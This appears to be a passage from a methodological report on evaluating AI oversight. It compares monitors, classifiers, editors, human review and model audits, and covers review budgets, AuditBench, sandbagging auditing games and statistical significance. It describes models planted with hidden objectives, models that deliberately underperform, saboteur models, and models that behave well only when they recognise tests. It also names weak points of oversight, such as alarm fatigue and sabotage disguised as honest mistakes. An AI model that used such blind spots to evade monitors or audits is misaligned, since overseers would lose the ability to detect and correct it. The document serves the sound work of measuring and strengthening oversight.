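The catch rate at a fixed review budget is the most useful of these measures for an operator, because it measures how much harm is caught at a false-positive rate the reviewers can handle. The budget should match the reviewers' capacity. Two people who each spend six hours a day on reviews, at five minutes a flag, can handle 144 flags a day. At 100,000 tasks a day, this allows a false-positive rate of about 0.14%. If developers report catch rates at several budgets, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, operators of different sizes can use the results.

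The budget limits flags on benign cases only. Pramod and colleagues point out that an operator can set this limit in advance without knowing how common misuse is. In real use, this limit hardly differs from a limit on all flags, because nearly all flagged tasks are benign. But in a test set where half the cases are harmful, a 2% limit on all flags would force even a perfect monitor to miss 96% of the harmful cases.

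Testers should set the threshold on separate benign cases and then check the false-positive rate on the test set. When Gao did this for a 10% budget, two monitors flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases. Comparing their catch rates at that threshold with those of a monitor that stayed within 10% would unfairly favor them.

There is a simple lower limit on how many benign cases this takes. Suppose testers set the threshold at the highest score among n independent benign cases, so that only a higher score leads to a flag. The true false-positive rate can exceed a budget α only if none of the n cases falls in the top-scoring share α of benign cases, which has a probability of about (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep this below 5%, they need

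n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

| Review budget | Benign cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget. Gao reported that no threshold could be justified, although the monitor raised no false alarms in the test. Even a large enough set of cases doesn't help if they differ from the tasks the monitor will be used on.

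A monitor can have a low overall false-positive rate but a high rate on one group of tasks. If coding makes up a tenth of an operator's benign tasks and all of a monitor's false alarms occur there, a 1% overall rate means it flags 10% of benign coding tasks. Gao suggests limiting the rate for each group separately, which requires enough benign cases from each group to estimate its rate.

### When no threshold fits the budget

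Some monitors can't meet a strict false-positive budget at any threshold. If a monitor rates tasks from 1 to 10 and gives 15% of benign tasks a 10, even the highest threshold flags that 15%. Pramod and colleagues call this lowest possible false-positive rate the saturation floor. A monitor with a floor of 15% can meet a 10% budget only by flagging nothing.

One of their monitors, whose instructions included eight worked examples, had this problem on decomposition attacks. Its operator could stay within the 10% budget by reviewing a random two-thirds of its flags, but that would catch only about two-thirds of attacks, even if every attack had received the top score. A simpler monitor that read only the current message caught 78.4% within the same budget, though its AUC was slightly lower (0.904 against 0.907).

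Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had an operating point at their chosen budget of 10%. At a 2% budget, they paired the three main monitors running on Gemma 4 with two kinds of attack, and five of the six combinations had no operating point. A 10% budget may suit an operator with 1,000 tasks a day, since 100 flags take a little over eight hours to review. With 100,000 tasks a day, the same budget produces 10,000 flags, which take more than 800 hours to review.

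A comparison should list such a monitor as "no threshold at this budget" and give its floor. Leaving it out would hide the failure, and reporting a catch rate of 0% would suggest that it can't tell harmful tasks from benign ones. The developer may be able to lower the floor by averaging several ratings, because a benign task then gets a 10 only if every rating is a 10. The averaged version is a different mechanism that uses more compute, so testers should list it separately.

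### Yes-or-no monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench

A monitor that only answers yes or no has a single operating point, so testers can't adjust it to a shared budget. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues asked 22 models for such verdicts on 3,010 cases. The cases form 1,505 pairs, each with one harmful and one benign response to the same kind of task. They cover three categories:

- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code
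- sycophancy and bias, in which a hint or a user's opinion sways the answer
- specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how someone will judge its work.

Across the models, the miss rate and false-positive rate had a correlation of −0.54. The models differed in ability as well as strictness, since many were worse than another model on both rates. Differences in strictness alone would have put their operating points close to a single curve. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few that no other model beat on both rates. The results can't show which of two such models would have the lower miss rate at the same false-positive rate.

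Changing a monitor's instructions often reduced one type of error but increased the other. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence of any misbehaviour, the monitors missed fewer safety and permission violations, but their false alarms rose sharply. Quoting evidence helped little with sycophancy and bias, perhaps because these are usually spread through a response rather than contained in one passage.

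The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives its results on specification gaming in code. The last two columns follow from the error rates if half the cases are harmful.

| Training data | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Permission violations in code | 86% | 6% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
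| Sycophancy and bias questions | 7% | 89% | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| All training data | 70% | 7% | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The version trained on sycophancy questions ranks first by F1, although it flags nearly everything. It ranks last by g-mean² and does worse than random flagging. None of the four would suit the operator with 100,000 tasks a day, because even a 6% false-positive rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms a day.

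Training did improve detection of familiar misbehaviour. In the test, the original model missed 59% of permission violations in code, with a false-positive rate of 29% in that category. The version trained on these violations missed none, and its false-positive rate was 3%. A comparison limited to that category would have made the trained version look excellent.

### Harsh and lenient severity scores

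Graded scores let testers move the threshold, but the same score can mean different things from different models. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate, from 1 to 10, the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. The researchers had inserted the failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real sessions.

Rank correlation measures how well a model orders the sessions, which is enough for someone who wants to read the 50 worst. Mean absolute error measures how far its scores are from the reference scores on average, which matters if every score above 8 triggers a review. The model with the best rank correlation didn't always have the lowest mean absolute error.

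Two of Apollo's examples show how this affects a shared threshold. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

| Scored by | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

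At a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 flags both sessions and Opus 4.8 flags neither. At a threshold of 5, Opus 4.8 flags only the serious one. Testers who applied a threshold of 7 to every model would conclude that Opus 4.8 had missed a serious failure, although it scored the serious session higher than the other. Testers can remove this disadvantage to Opus 4.8 by setting a separate threshold for each model based on the same review budget. No threshold can separate the two sessions for GPT-5.5, because it gave both the same score.

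Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model several times. Repeated runs cancel random variation but don't correct a model's tendency to score too high or too low, while the biases of different models partly offset each other. Averages can also fall between whole-number scores, which gives operators more thresholds to choose from.

The reference scores came from a more elaborate process that also used language models, so a model could do well by sharing that process's biases. Apollo Research checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 99. Only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, so there is little evidence about the top of the scale, where an operator with a small budget would set the threshold. The study doesn't report miss rates or false-positive rates.

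### One scale for different mechanisms

A trusted editor flags nothing, so it has no false-positive rate. To compare it with a classifier or monitor, testers can measure what happens to the tasks:

- harms passed: how many harmful tasks still cause harm
- successful tasks lost: how many fewer benign tasks succeed than would without the mechanism.

Suppose that 90% of the 100,000 daily tasks normally succeed and 10 tasks are harmful. A classifier that blocks 0.5% of benign tasks loses about 450 successful ones, since a tenth of the blocked tasks would have failed anyway. A monitor that blocks 1% loses 900. An editor works on every task and sometimes breaks one, which reduces successes from 90,000 to 86,000.

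| Option | Successful tasks lost | Harms passed | Extra tasks lost per extra harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 10 | – |
| Classifier | 450 | 4 | 75 |
| Blocking monitor | 900 | 2 | 225 |
| Editor | 4,000 | 1 | 3,100 |

All of these are on the safety-usefulness frontier, because none is better than another on one measure without being worse on the other. A second monitor that lost 1,000 tasks and let 3 harms through would not be on the frontier, because the first monitor is better on both measures.

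An operator can use the last column to choose between mechanisms. Moving from the monitor to the editor prevents one more harm a day but loses 3,100 successful tasks. An operator should choose the editor over the monitor only if they would give up at least that many tasks to prevent one more harm. The editor's average, 4,000 tasks lost for 9 harms prevented, is only about 444 tasks per harm, which hides how many are lost to prevent the last one. If some harms are much worse than others, testers can weight them by severity, but they should also publish the unweighted counts.

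To measure lost tasks, testers should run the same benign tasks with and without each mechanism. Counting blocks isn't enough, because an agent may find another way to finish the task after a block, as often happens with Anthropic's auto mode. Agents also fail at random, so testers should run each task several times, especially when the mechanism is an editor, which may repair some tasks while breaking others.

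### Matching on usefulness

The table doesn't show whether the editor is better than the monitor at preventing harm or just stricter. To find out, testers can lower the monitor's threshold until it also loses 4,000 successful tasks. That happens at a false-positive rate of 4,000 / 90,000, or about 4.4%.

The result depends on how many more harmful tasks the monitor catches at the new threshold. If it catches 95%, it passes an average of 0.5 a day, and the editor is no longer on the frontier because it passes one a day for the same loss of usefulness. If the monitor catches only 85%, it passes 1.5 a day, and the editor is better at this level of usefulness. Testers can also match the two on safety by finding the threshold at which the monitor passes one harmful task a day and counting the tasks it loses at that threshold.

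A monitor may have no threshold that gives exactly 4.4%. For detectors in general, Axelsson describes getting around this by choosing at random between two settings. If the nearest thresholds give 3% and 6%, using the 3% threshold on about half of the tasks and the 6% threshold on the rest gives a false-positive rate of roughly 4.4%. The catch rate is then the average of the two thresholds' catch rates, weighted by how often each is used.

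The same idea provides a stricter test for new mechanisms. If an operator sends a random half of all tasks to the monitor and the other half to the editor, the combination loses 2,450 successful tasks and passes 1.5 harms on average. A new mechanism that lost 2,450 tasks and passed 1.6 harms would not be on the frontier, even though neither the monitor nor the editor alone beats it on both measures, because the random combination loses the same number of tasks and passes fewer harms.

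The usefulness lost to a false positive also depends on what happens after a flag. Monitor B flags 10% of benign tasks, so blocking everything it flags would lose 9,000 successful tasks. If the editor rewrites only the flagged tasks, the loss is about a tenth of the editor's usual 4,000, or 400. B catches 90% of harmful tasks and the editor stops 90% of those, which leaves 1.9 harms a day. By this calculation, the combination beats both the classifier and the blocking monitor, even though B would overwhelm any human reviewers. The calculation assumes that the editor works as well on suspicious-looking tasks as on the rest, so testers would have to run the combination to confirm the result.

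### Adding human review

Operators can also send flagged tasks to people instead of blocking them. In the example, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 1,000 tasks a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for ten people. That is more than ten hours of review for each harmful task caught.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of the harmful tasks they see and wrongly stop 2% of the benign ones.

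| Option | Successful tasks lost | Harms passed | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocks every flagged task | 900 | 2 | 0 |
| People decide on every flagged task | 18 | 2.8 | 83 |

Each day, human review saves 882 successful tasks but lets through 0.8 more harms. It takes just under six minutes of work per task saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the tasks, so testers should report the hours of work separately and let operators put a price on them.

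It may be optimistic to assume that reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful tasks they see. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would stop about one of the eight harmful tasks the monitor flags, and nine of the ten harmful tasks overall would get through. But the testers had no flag to warn them, so reviewers who know a monitor found something suspicious should do better.

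People who review alarms may do worse as false alarms accumulate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but took evidence from power stations and factories to suggest that most operators would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false. In the example, more than 99% are false. He also mentions old security advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

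A test of human review needs a realistic mix of harmful and harmless cases. If half the cases in the queue are harmful, reviewers will expect harm and probably find more of it than they would in practice. Testers can instead add a few known harmful cases to a long queue of ordinary false alarms and count how many the reviewers stop.

A threshold that is reasonable for blocking may be far too low for human review. At the 4.4% false-positive rate that matched the editor, the monitor would produce about 4,450 flags a day, which would take 370 hours to review. Better explanations could let reviewers handle a higher rate. If quoting the suspicious step halves the review time, the same staff can handle twice as many flags. Testers should measure this time, because quoting evidence also increased false alarms in some of Yang and colleagues' tests.

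The timing of the review also affects how many harms are passed and how many benign tasks are lost. If flagged tasks wait for a decision, reviewers can prevent the harm, but some benign tasks will finish too late to be useful and count as lost. If the agent keeps working during the wait, harm that occurs before the reviewer reaches the case counts as passed, even if the reviewer later recognises it.

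## Comparing audits with each other and with monitors

Testers can measure a monitor on thousands of tasks, but an audit investigates a whole model and produces one report. Each investigation therefore counts as one data point, and most studies have only a few. An auditor who judged five models by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

Someone also has to grade the report. Testers have to decide beforehand whether a partly correct finding counts, such as "biased on foreign policy" when the model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They should also hide from the graders which auditor wrote which report.

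In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what objective their colleagues had planted in it, and three found the objective. But people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the AuditBench models by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. They trained two more on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

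Many of these models confessed when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained one model of each pair on conversations with the confessions removed. They trained the other with a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and this reduced confessions further. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, there are 56 models.

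The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told that each model it investigated had a planted behaviour, but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to settle on at most ten candidates, and the grader accepted a candidate only if it strongly implied the true behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 times in all.

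One set contained only ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion (the model continues raw text), with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent writes the start of the model's answer), with a helper | 51.6% |
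| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The type of model being audited mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had not gone through KTO, and on 22.2% with the hardest, which were trained on conversations and had gone through KTO. The best tool succeeded on 58.0% of attempts overall, with about 85% on document-trained models and about 31% on conversation-trained ones. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped on the easiest group but lowered success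 on both KTO groups.

Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier. The 14 behaviours are now public, so an auditor who submitted ten of them without asking the model a single question would succeed on 10/14, or 71%, of the models, which is more than any tool in the table. Future tests need unpublished behaviours, and their results should include how often the auditor's first guess is right as well as how often any of the ten is.

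These figures come from a corrected version of the study. In the original KTO training data, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so some models began writing the user's replies as well as their own. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the investigation transcripts they sampled, nearly all from KTO models. They repaired the data, retrained the models and ran all the experiments again.

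### From evidence to conclusion

The "tool-to-agent gap" is Sheshadri and colleagues' term for the difference between what a tool exposes and what the agent concludes. For example, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it without a helper.

A tool can also draw attention away from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified models that defer to mistaken users more often (in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat alone), but identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 of 64, compared with 60).

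In other cases, the agent saw the evidence but misread it. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

Testers should grade a tool's output separately from the agent's conclusion. If the output contains the answer but the conclusion doesn't, a better agent may be able to use the same tool. In one case studied by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent using only chat discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 investigations. When the agent also had a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into labelled topics, it noticed several topics about regulation, asked about them and succeeded in eight of 16.

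What the auditor reads also affects the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. For one pair of auditor and target, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Across pairs, most of the increase also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered scores, in one pair from 4.8 to 1.3. Two developers could therefore publish very different scores for the same model just because they gave their auditors different documents.

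The three models that graded these transcripts agreed only moderately (between 0.63 and 0.75 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa), so a comparison of audits should use several graders and report how often they differ.

### Clean control models

AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't show how often the agent would falsely report a serious hidden behaviour. This matters even more if an audit only has to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, because an auditor who reports a problem every time would then have a miss rate of 0%.

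*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three that didn't. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart without training the models, and then another 80 in which it could train them. The table compares its verdicts with those of two auditors who don't investigate.

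| Auditor | Underperforming models flagged (of 2) | Clean models flagged (of 3) | Correct verdicts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, before it could train the models | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Team, after it could train them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flags every model | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Clears every model | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the test had included only the bad models, the team would have seemed to catch half of them. With the clean models included, the team did worse in the first phase than if it had given every model the same verdict, whether "clean" or "bad". It also said it was confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was one of the two underperformers. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the team flagged all three clean models, which is a clear warning.

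The clean models were hard to identify because the first team had given two of them odd habits. One overused double negatives, and the other switched languages while reasoning. One of the underperformers also overused double negatives, so that habit didn't distinguish clean models from underperformers.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company and kept two benign versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence about the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. All three saboteurs scored much worse than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so did the benign versions. The production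 model would therefore have been a poor control, since comparing the saboteurs with it would mostly have detected the extra training.

The best control therefore goes through the same kind of training without acquiring the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models and controls this way in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. One model failed to warn users of obvious dangers when told that nobody would review its answers, while its control always warned them. The researchers tried ten known methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, and each drew it from the models and their controls at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, they might have counted some of those results as successful detections.

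Testers also need many clean models to measure an auditor's false-positive rate. An auditor who wrongly flags half of all clean models still has a one-in-four chance of clearing both models in a test that uses only two. By the same calculation as for review budgets, an auditor has to clear 29 out of 29 clean models before testers can be reasonably sure that the false-positive rate is below 10%.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

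Planting a behaviour in a model gives testers a known answer, which they need to measure a miss rate. But it may also leave traces that a behaviour from ordinary training would not, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects auditing. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then tried four tools that read or change a model's internal activity. The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. It was often lowest when the researchers mixed the quirk into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted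 behaviour would arise naturally.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. Retraining them by a gentler method restored much of the lost quality. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more one tool, the logit lens, tended to improve at exposing its rule. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, testers can't correct for planting by subtracting a fixed amount from every success rate. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that had checked only how strongly models showed the behaviour. The corrected version adds a check of three retrained models, which kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions.

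A few studies have tested audits on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues trained a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting it to learn faster if it already had the tendency. They tested this on a Qwen model that, in an earlier search, had claimed to have run code when it hadn't. Adjusting 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of adjusting them all. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found, the figure was 0%. This is encouraging, but the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first, and the researchers didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

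Nobody has a complete list of a new model's natural behaviours, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit missed. Outsiders can still find individual misses. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had not caught. METR also suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results.

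Planted behaviours are most useful for finding weaknesses in audits. An audit that misses an obvious planted behaviour will probably miss subtler natural ones. If an audit finds the planted behaviour, testers should check whether it also finds some known natural behaviours, and whether competing audits rank in the same order on both kinds.

### What an audit's access allows it to conclude

Two audits may also differ because one auditor could see more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can support. The audits it describes cover a company's practices as well as its models.

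| Level | Duration | Main access | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that also corrupts the auditors' monitoring |
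| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They couldn't conclude that the company follows its own safety rules, because they take most of its statements at face value. At level 2, they could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure for one system.

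Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

An auditor's access to a model can determine which methods the auditor can use. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but an auditor who can only send queries can't train a model. More access doesn't guarantee a better result, though. The same training also improved some clean models, and the best AuditBench tools didn't need to read the model's internal activity. A fair comparison gives competing auditors the same access or reports the level of access with each result.

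An audit's conclusion applies only to the configuration the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter's threshold can change the risk even when the model stays the same. If an operator changes a monitor's threshold after an audit of the whole system, the auditors may need to repeat part of it.

### An audit beside a monitor

An audit lowers the chance that a developer deploys a bad model, whereas a monitor lowers the harm that each deployed model does. Testers can compare them by estimating how much harm remains when each is used.

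Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of being bad, and that a bad model would commit 100 equally harmful acts if nobody stopped it. An audit catches half of bad models and wrongly holds back 10% of good ones. A monitor stops 80% of harmful acts. If good models do no harm, the expected number of harmful acts per new model is

0.05 × 100 × a × m,

where a is the share of bad models that pass the audit and m is the share of their harmful acts that get past the monitor. Either is 1 if the developer doesn't use that mechanism.

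| Option | Calculation | Expected harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 × 100 | 5 |
| Audit alone | 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Monitor alone | 0.05 × 100 × 0.2 | 1 |
| Both, with independent failures | 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.5 |

The monitor prevents more harm than the audit here, and adding the audit halves the remaining harm. But out of every 100 models, the audit holds back 9.5 good ones and 2.5 bad ones, so 79% of the models it stops are good. Of the 88 that pass, 2.8% are bad. A developer who replaces every rejected model with a new candidate until one passes should use 2.8% instead of 2.5%, which gives about 0.57 harmful acts with both mechanisms.

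The ranking can reverse if a single successful act is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a bad model makes ten attempts and the monitor stops each with a probability of 80%, independently. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chance of disaster is then 4.5% with the monitor alone and 2.5% with the audit alone. If the operator withdraws the model after the first flag, a disaster occurs only if the first attempt succeeds, and the chance with the monitor alone falls to 1%.

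This calculation is difficult to do with real numbers because audit scores aren't probabilities of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in 16 scenarios that gave a model an unnecessary opportunity to weaken a control over itself. It notes that harm in real use would also require a similar opportunity, the ability to defeat real controls, and behaviour that persists outside scenarios the model may recognise as artificial. The example also leaves out the accidents and misuse involving good models that monitors stop.

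### When both miss the same models

Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the monitor works equally well on the bad models the audit catches and on those it passes. But a subtle saboteur may escape both. Treutlein and colleagues note that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder for their audit to detect, and a monitor that looks for suspicious actions would probably struggle with it too.

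The table keeps the monitor's average at 80% but divides its successes differently between the two groups.

| Harmful acts stopped, models the audit catches | Harmful acts stopped, models it passes | Expected harmful acts, monitor alone | Expected harmful acts, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 70% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 60% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the audit prevents no additional harm, because the monitor would have stopped everything the rejected models did. The developer still loses 9.5 good models in every 100, so using both is no longer on the safety-usefulness frontier. Neither mechanism's error rates have changed, so testing the audit and the monitor separately cannot reveal the difference.

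A monitor can catch some misbehaviour that an audit misses, such as when a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passes the audit, and then misbehaves openly in real use. The auditor and the monitor are more likely to miss the same misbehaviour if they run on the same language model or look for the same signs.

To test whether a monitor catches what an audit misses, testers can run both on the same set of models with planted behaviours. They audit each model, run all the models on simulated tasks under the monitor regardless of the audit's verdict, and calculate the monitor's success separately for the models that passed the audit.

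Using an audit may change which monitor a developer should choose. Suppose we expect 5 attempted harmful acts, 2.5 of them by models that pass the audit. Monitor A stops 80% of all attempts but only 70% of those by models that pass, while Monitor B stops 75% of all attempts and 85% of those by models that pass. Without the audit, A is better, since it lets through 1 expected harmful act and B lets through 1.25. With the audit, B lets through half as many as A, 0.375 against 0.75.

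## Deciding whether a difference is real and reporting it

Testers compare oversight mechanisms, such as two monitors or a monitor and an audit, on a limited set of cases. A different set would have given slightly different results, so one mechanism can come out ahead by luck. Testers can estimate how likely that is, but the calculation has to account for how they collected the cases and chose the thresholds.

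### Running both mechanisms on the same cases

Suppose Mechanisms A and B have the same false-positive rate and face the same 500 attacks. A misses 30 (6%) and B misses 45 (9%), including 20 attacks that both miss.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 445 | 25 |
| A misses | 10 | 20 |

Only the 35 attacks on which A and B differ help to tell them apart. If A and B were equally good, each of these attacks would be as likely to get past A as past B, like a coin toss. The chance that 35 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 25, in either direction, is about 0.02. This is the p-value, and the calculation is McNemar's test.

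If the testers had run A and B on separate sets of 500 attacks and counted the same 30 and 45 misses, the p-value would be about 0.07. The calculation has to allow for the possibility that one set contained harder attacks. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the difference is significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired one. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated tests, runs from 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points with pairing and from −0.3 to 6.3 without it.

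Pairing helps most when the mechanisms tend to miss the same attacks. If B had missed all 30 of the attacks that A missed, plus 15 others, the p-value would be below 0.0001. If they had shared only three misses, it would be about 0.09. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends pairing whenever two language models answer the same questions, because it makes the comparison more precise without additional testing.

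Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases a test needs. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference δ at the 0.05 cutoff, it comes to about

n = 7.85 · V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the case-by-case differences between the mechanisms. In the example, V is about 0.069, so a true difference of three points takes about 600 attacks. If A and B still disagreed on 7% of attacks but the true difference were one point, the test would need about 5,500.

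A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two mechanisms are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To claim that they are, testers should choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such margins. It also compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference. Testers can do the same by running one mechanism twice and treating the runs as two mechanisms. If they repeat this check many times and find a significant difference much more often than one time in 20, something is wrong with the procedure.

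The more mechanisms testers compare, the more differences they will find by chance. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, which form 136 pairs. If all 17 were equally good, about seven pairs would still differ significantly at the 0.05 cutoff. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the comparison of A with B had the smallest p-value of ten comparisons, that p-value would rise from about 0.02 to nearly 0.2.

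*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a free statistics program, applied this correction to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the models' total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

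### Cases from the same scenario

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent, but testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variations of each. A monitor that misses one variation will probably miss others. Suppose that the 500 attacks consist of 20 variations of each of 25 scenarios, and that results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The 500 attacks then carry as much information as

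500 / (1 + (20 − 1) · 0.2) ≈ 104

independent ones. With a correlation of 0, they would count as 500, and with a correlation of 1, as 25.

The relevant correlation for a paired comparison is the one among the differences between A and B. If this is also 0.2, the confidence interval widens from 0.7–5.3 points to roughly −2 to 8 points, and the p-value rises from about 0.02 to about 0.25. A's lead may then be due only to the chance selection of scenarios.

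Writing more variations of each scenario hardly helps, because at this correlation 25 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 25 / 0.2 = 125 independent cases. If the testers instead wrote 100 scenarios with five variations each, the 500 attacks would be equivalent to about 278 independent cases.

Miller measured the effect of related questions on real tests of language models. One of them, DROP, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The standard error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, was 3.05 times as large after accounting for the shared passages. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large.

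Testers can avoid estimating the correlation by using a bootstrap that resamples scenarios:

1. Draw 25 scenarios at random from the 25, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every case from each scenario drawn, together with both mechanisms' results on it.
3. Calculate the difference between the miss rates of A and B.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

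Repeated runs of the same attack also belong together and don't count as new cases. Benign cases from the same session belong together too. If the testers chose thresholds on the test data, they have to choose them again in every repetition.

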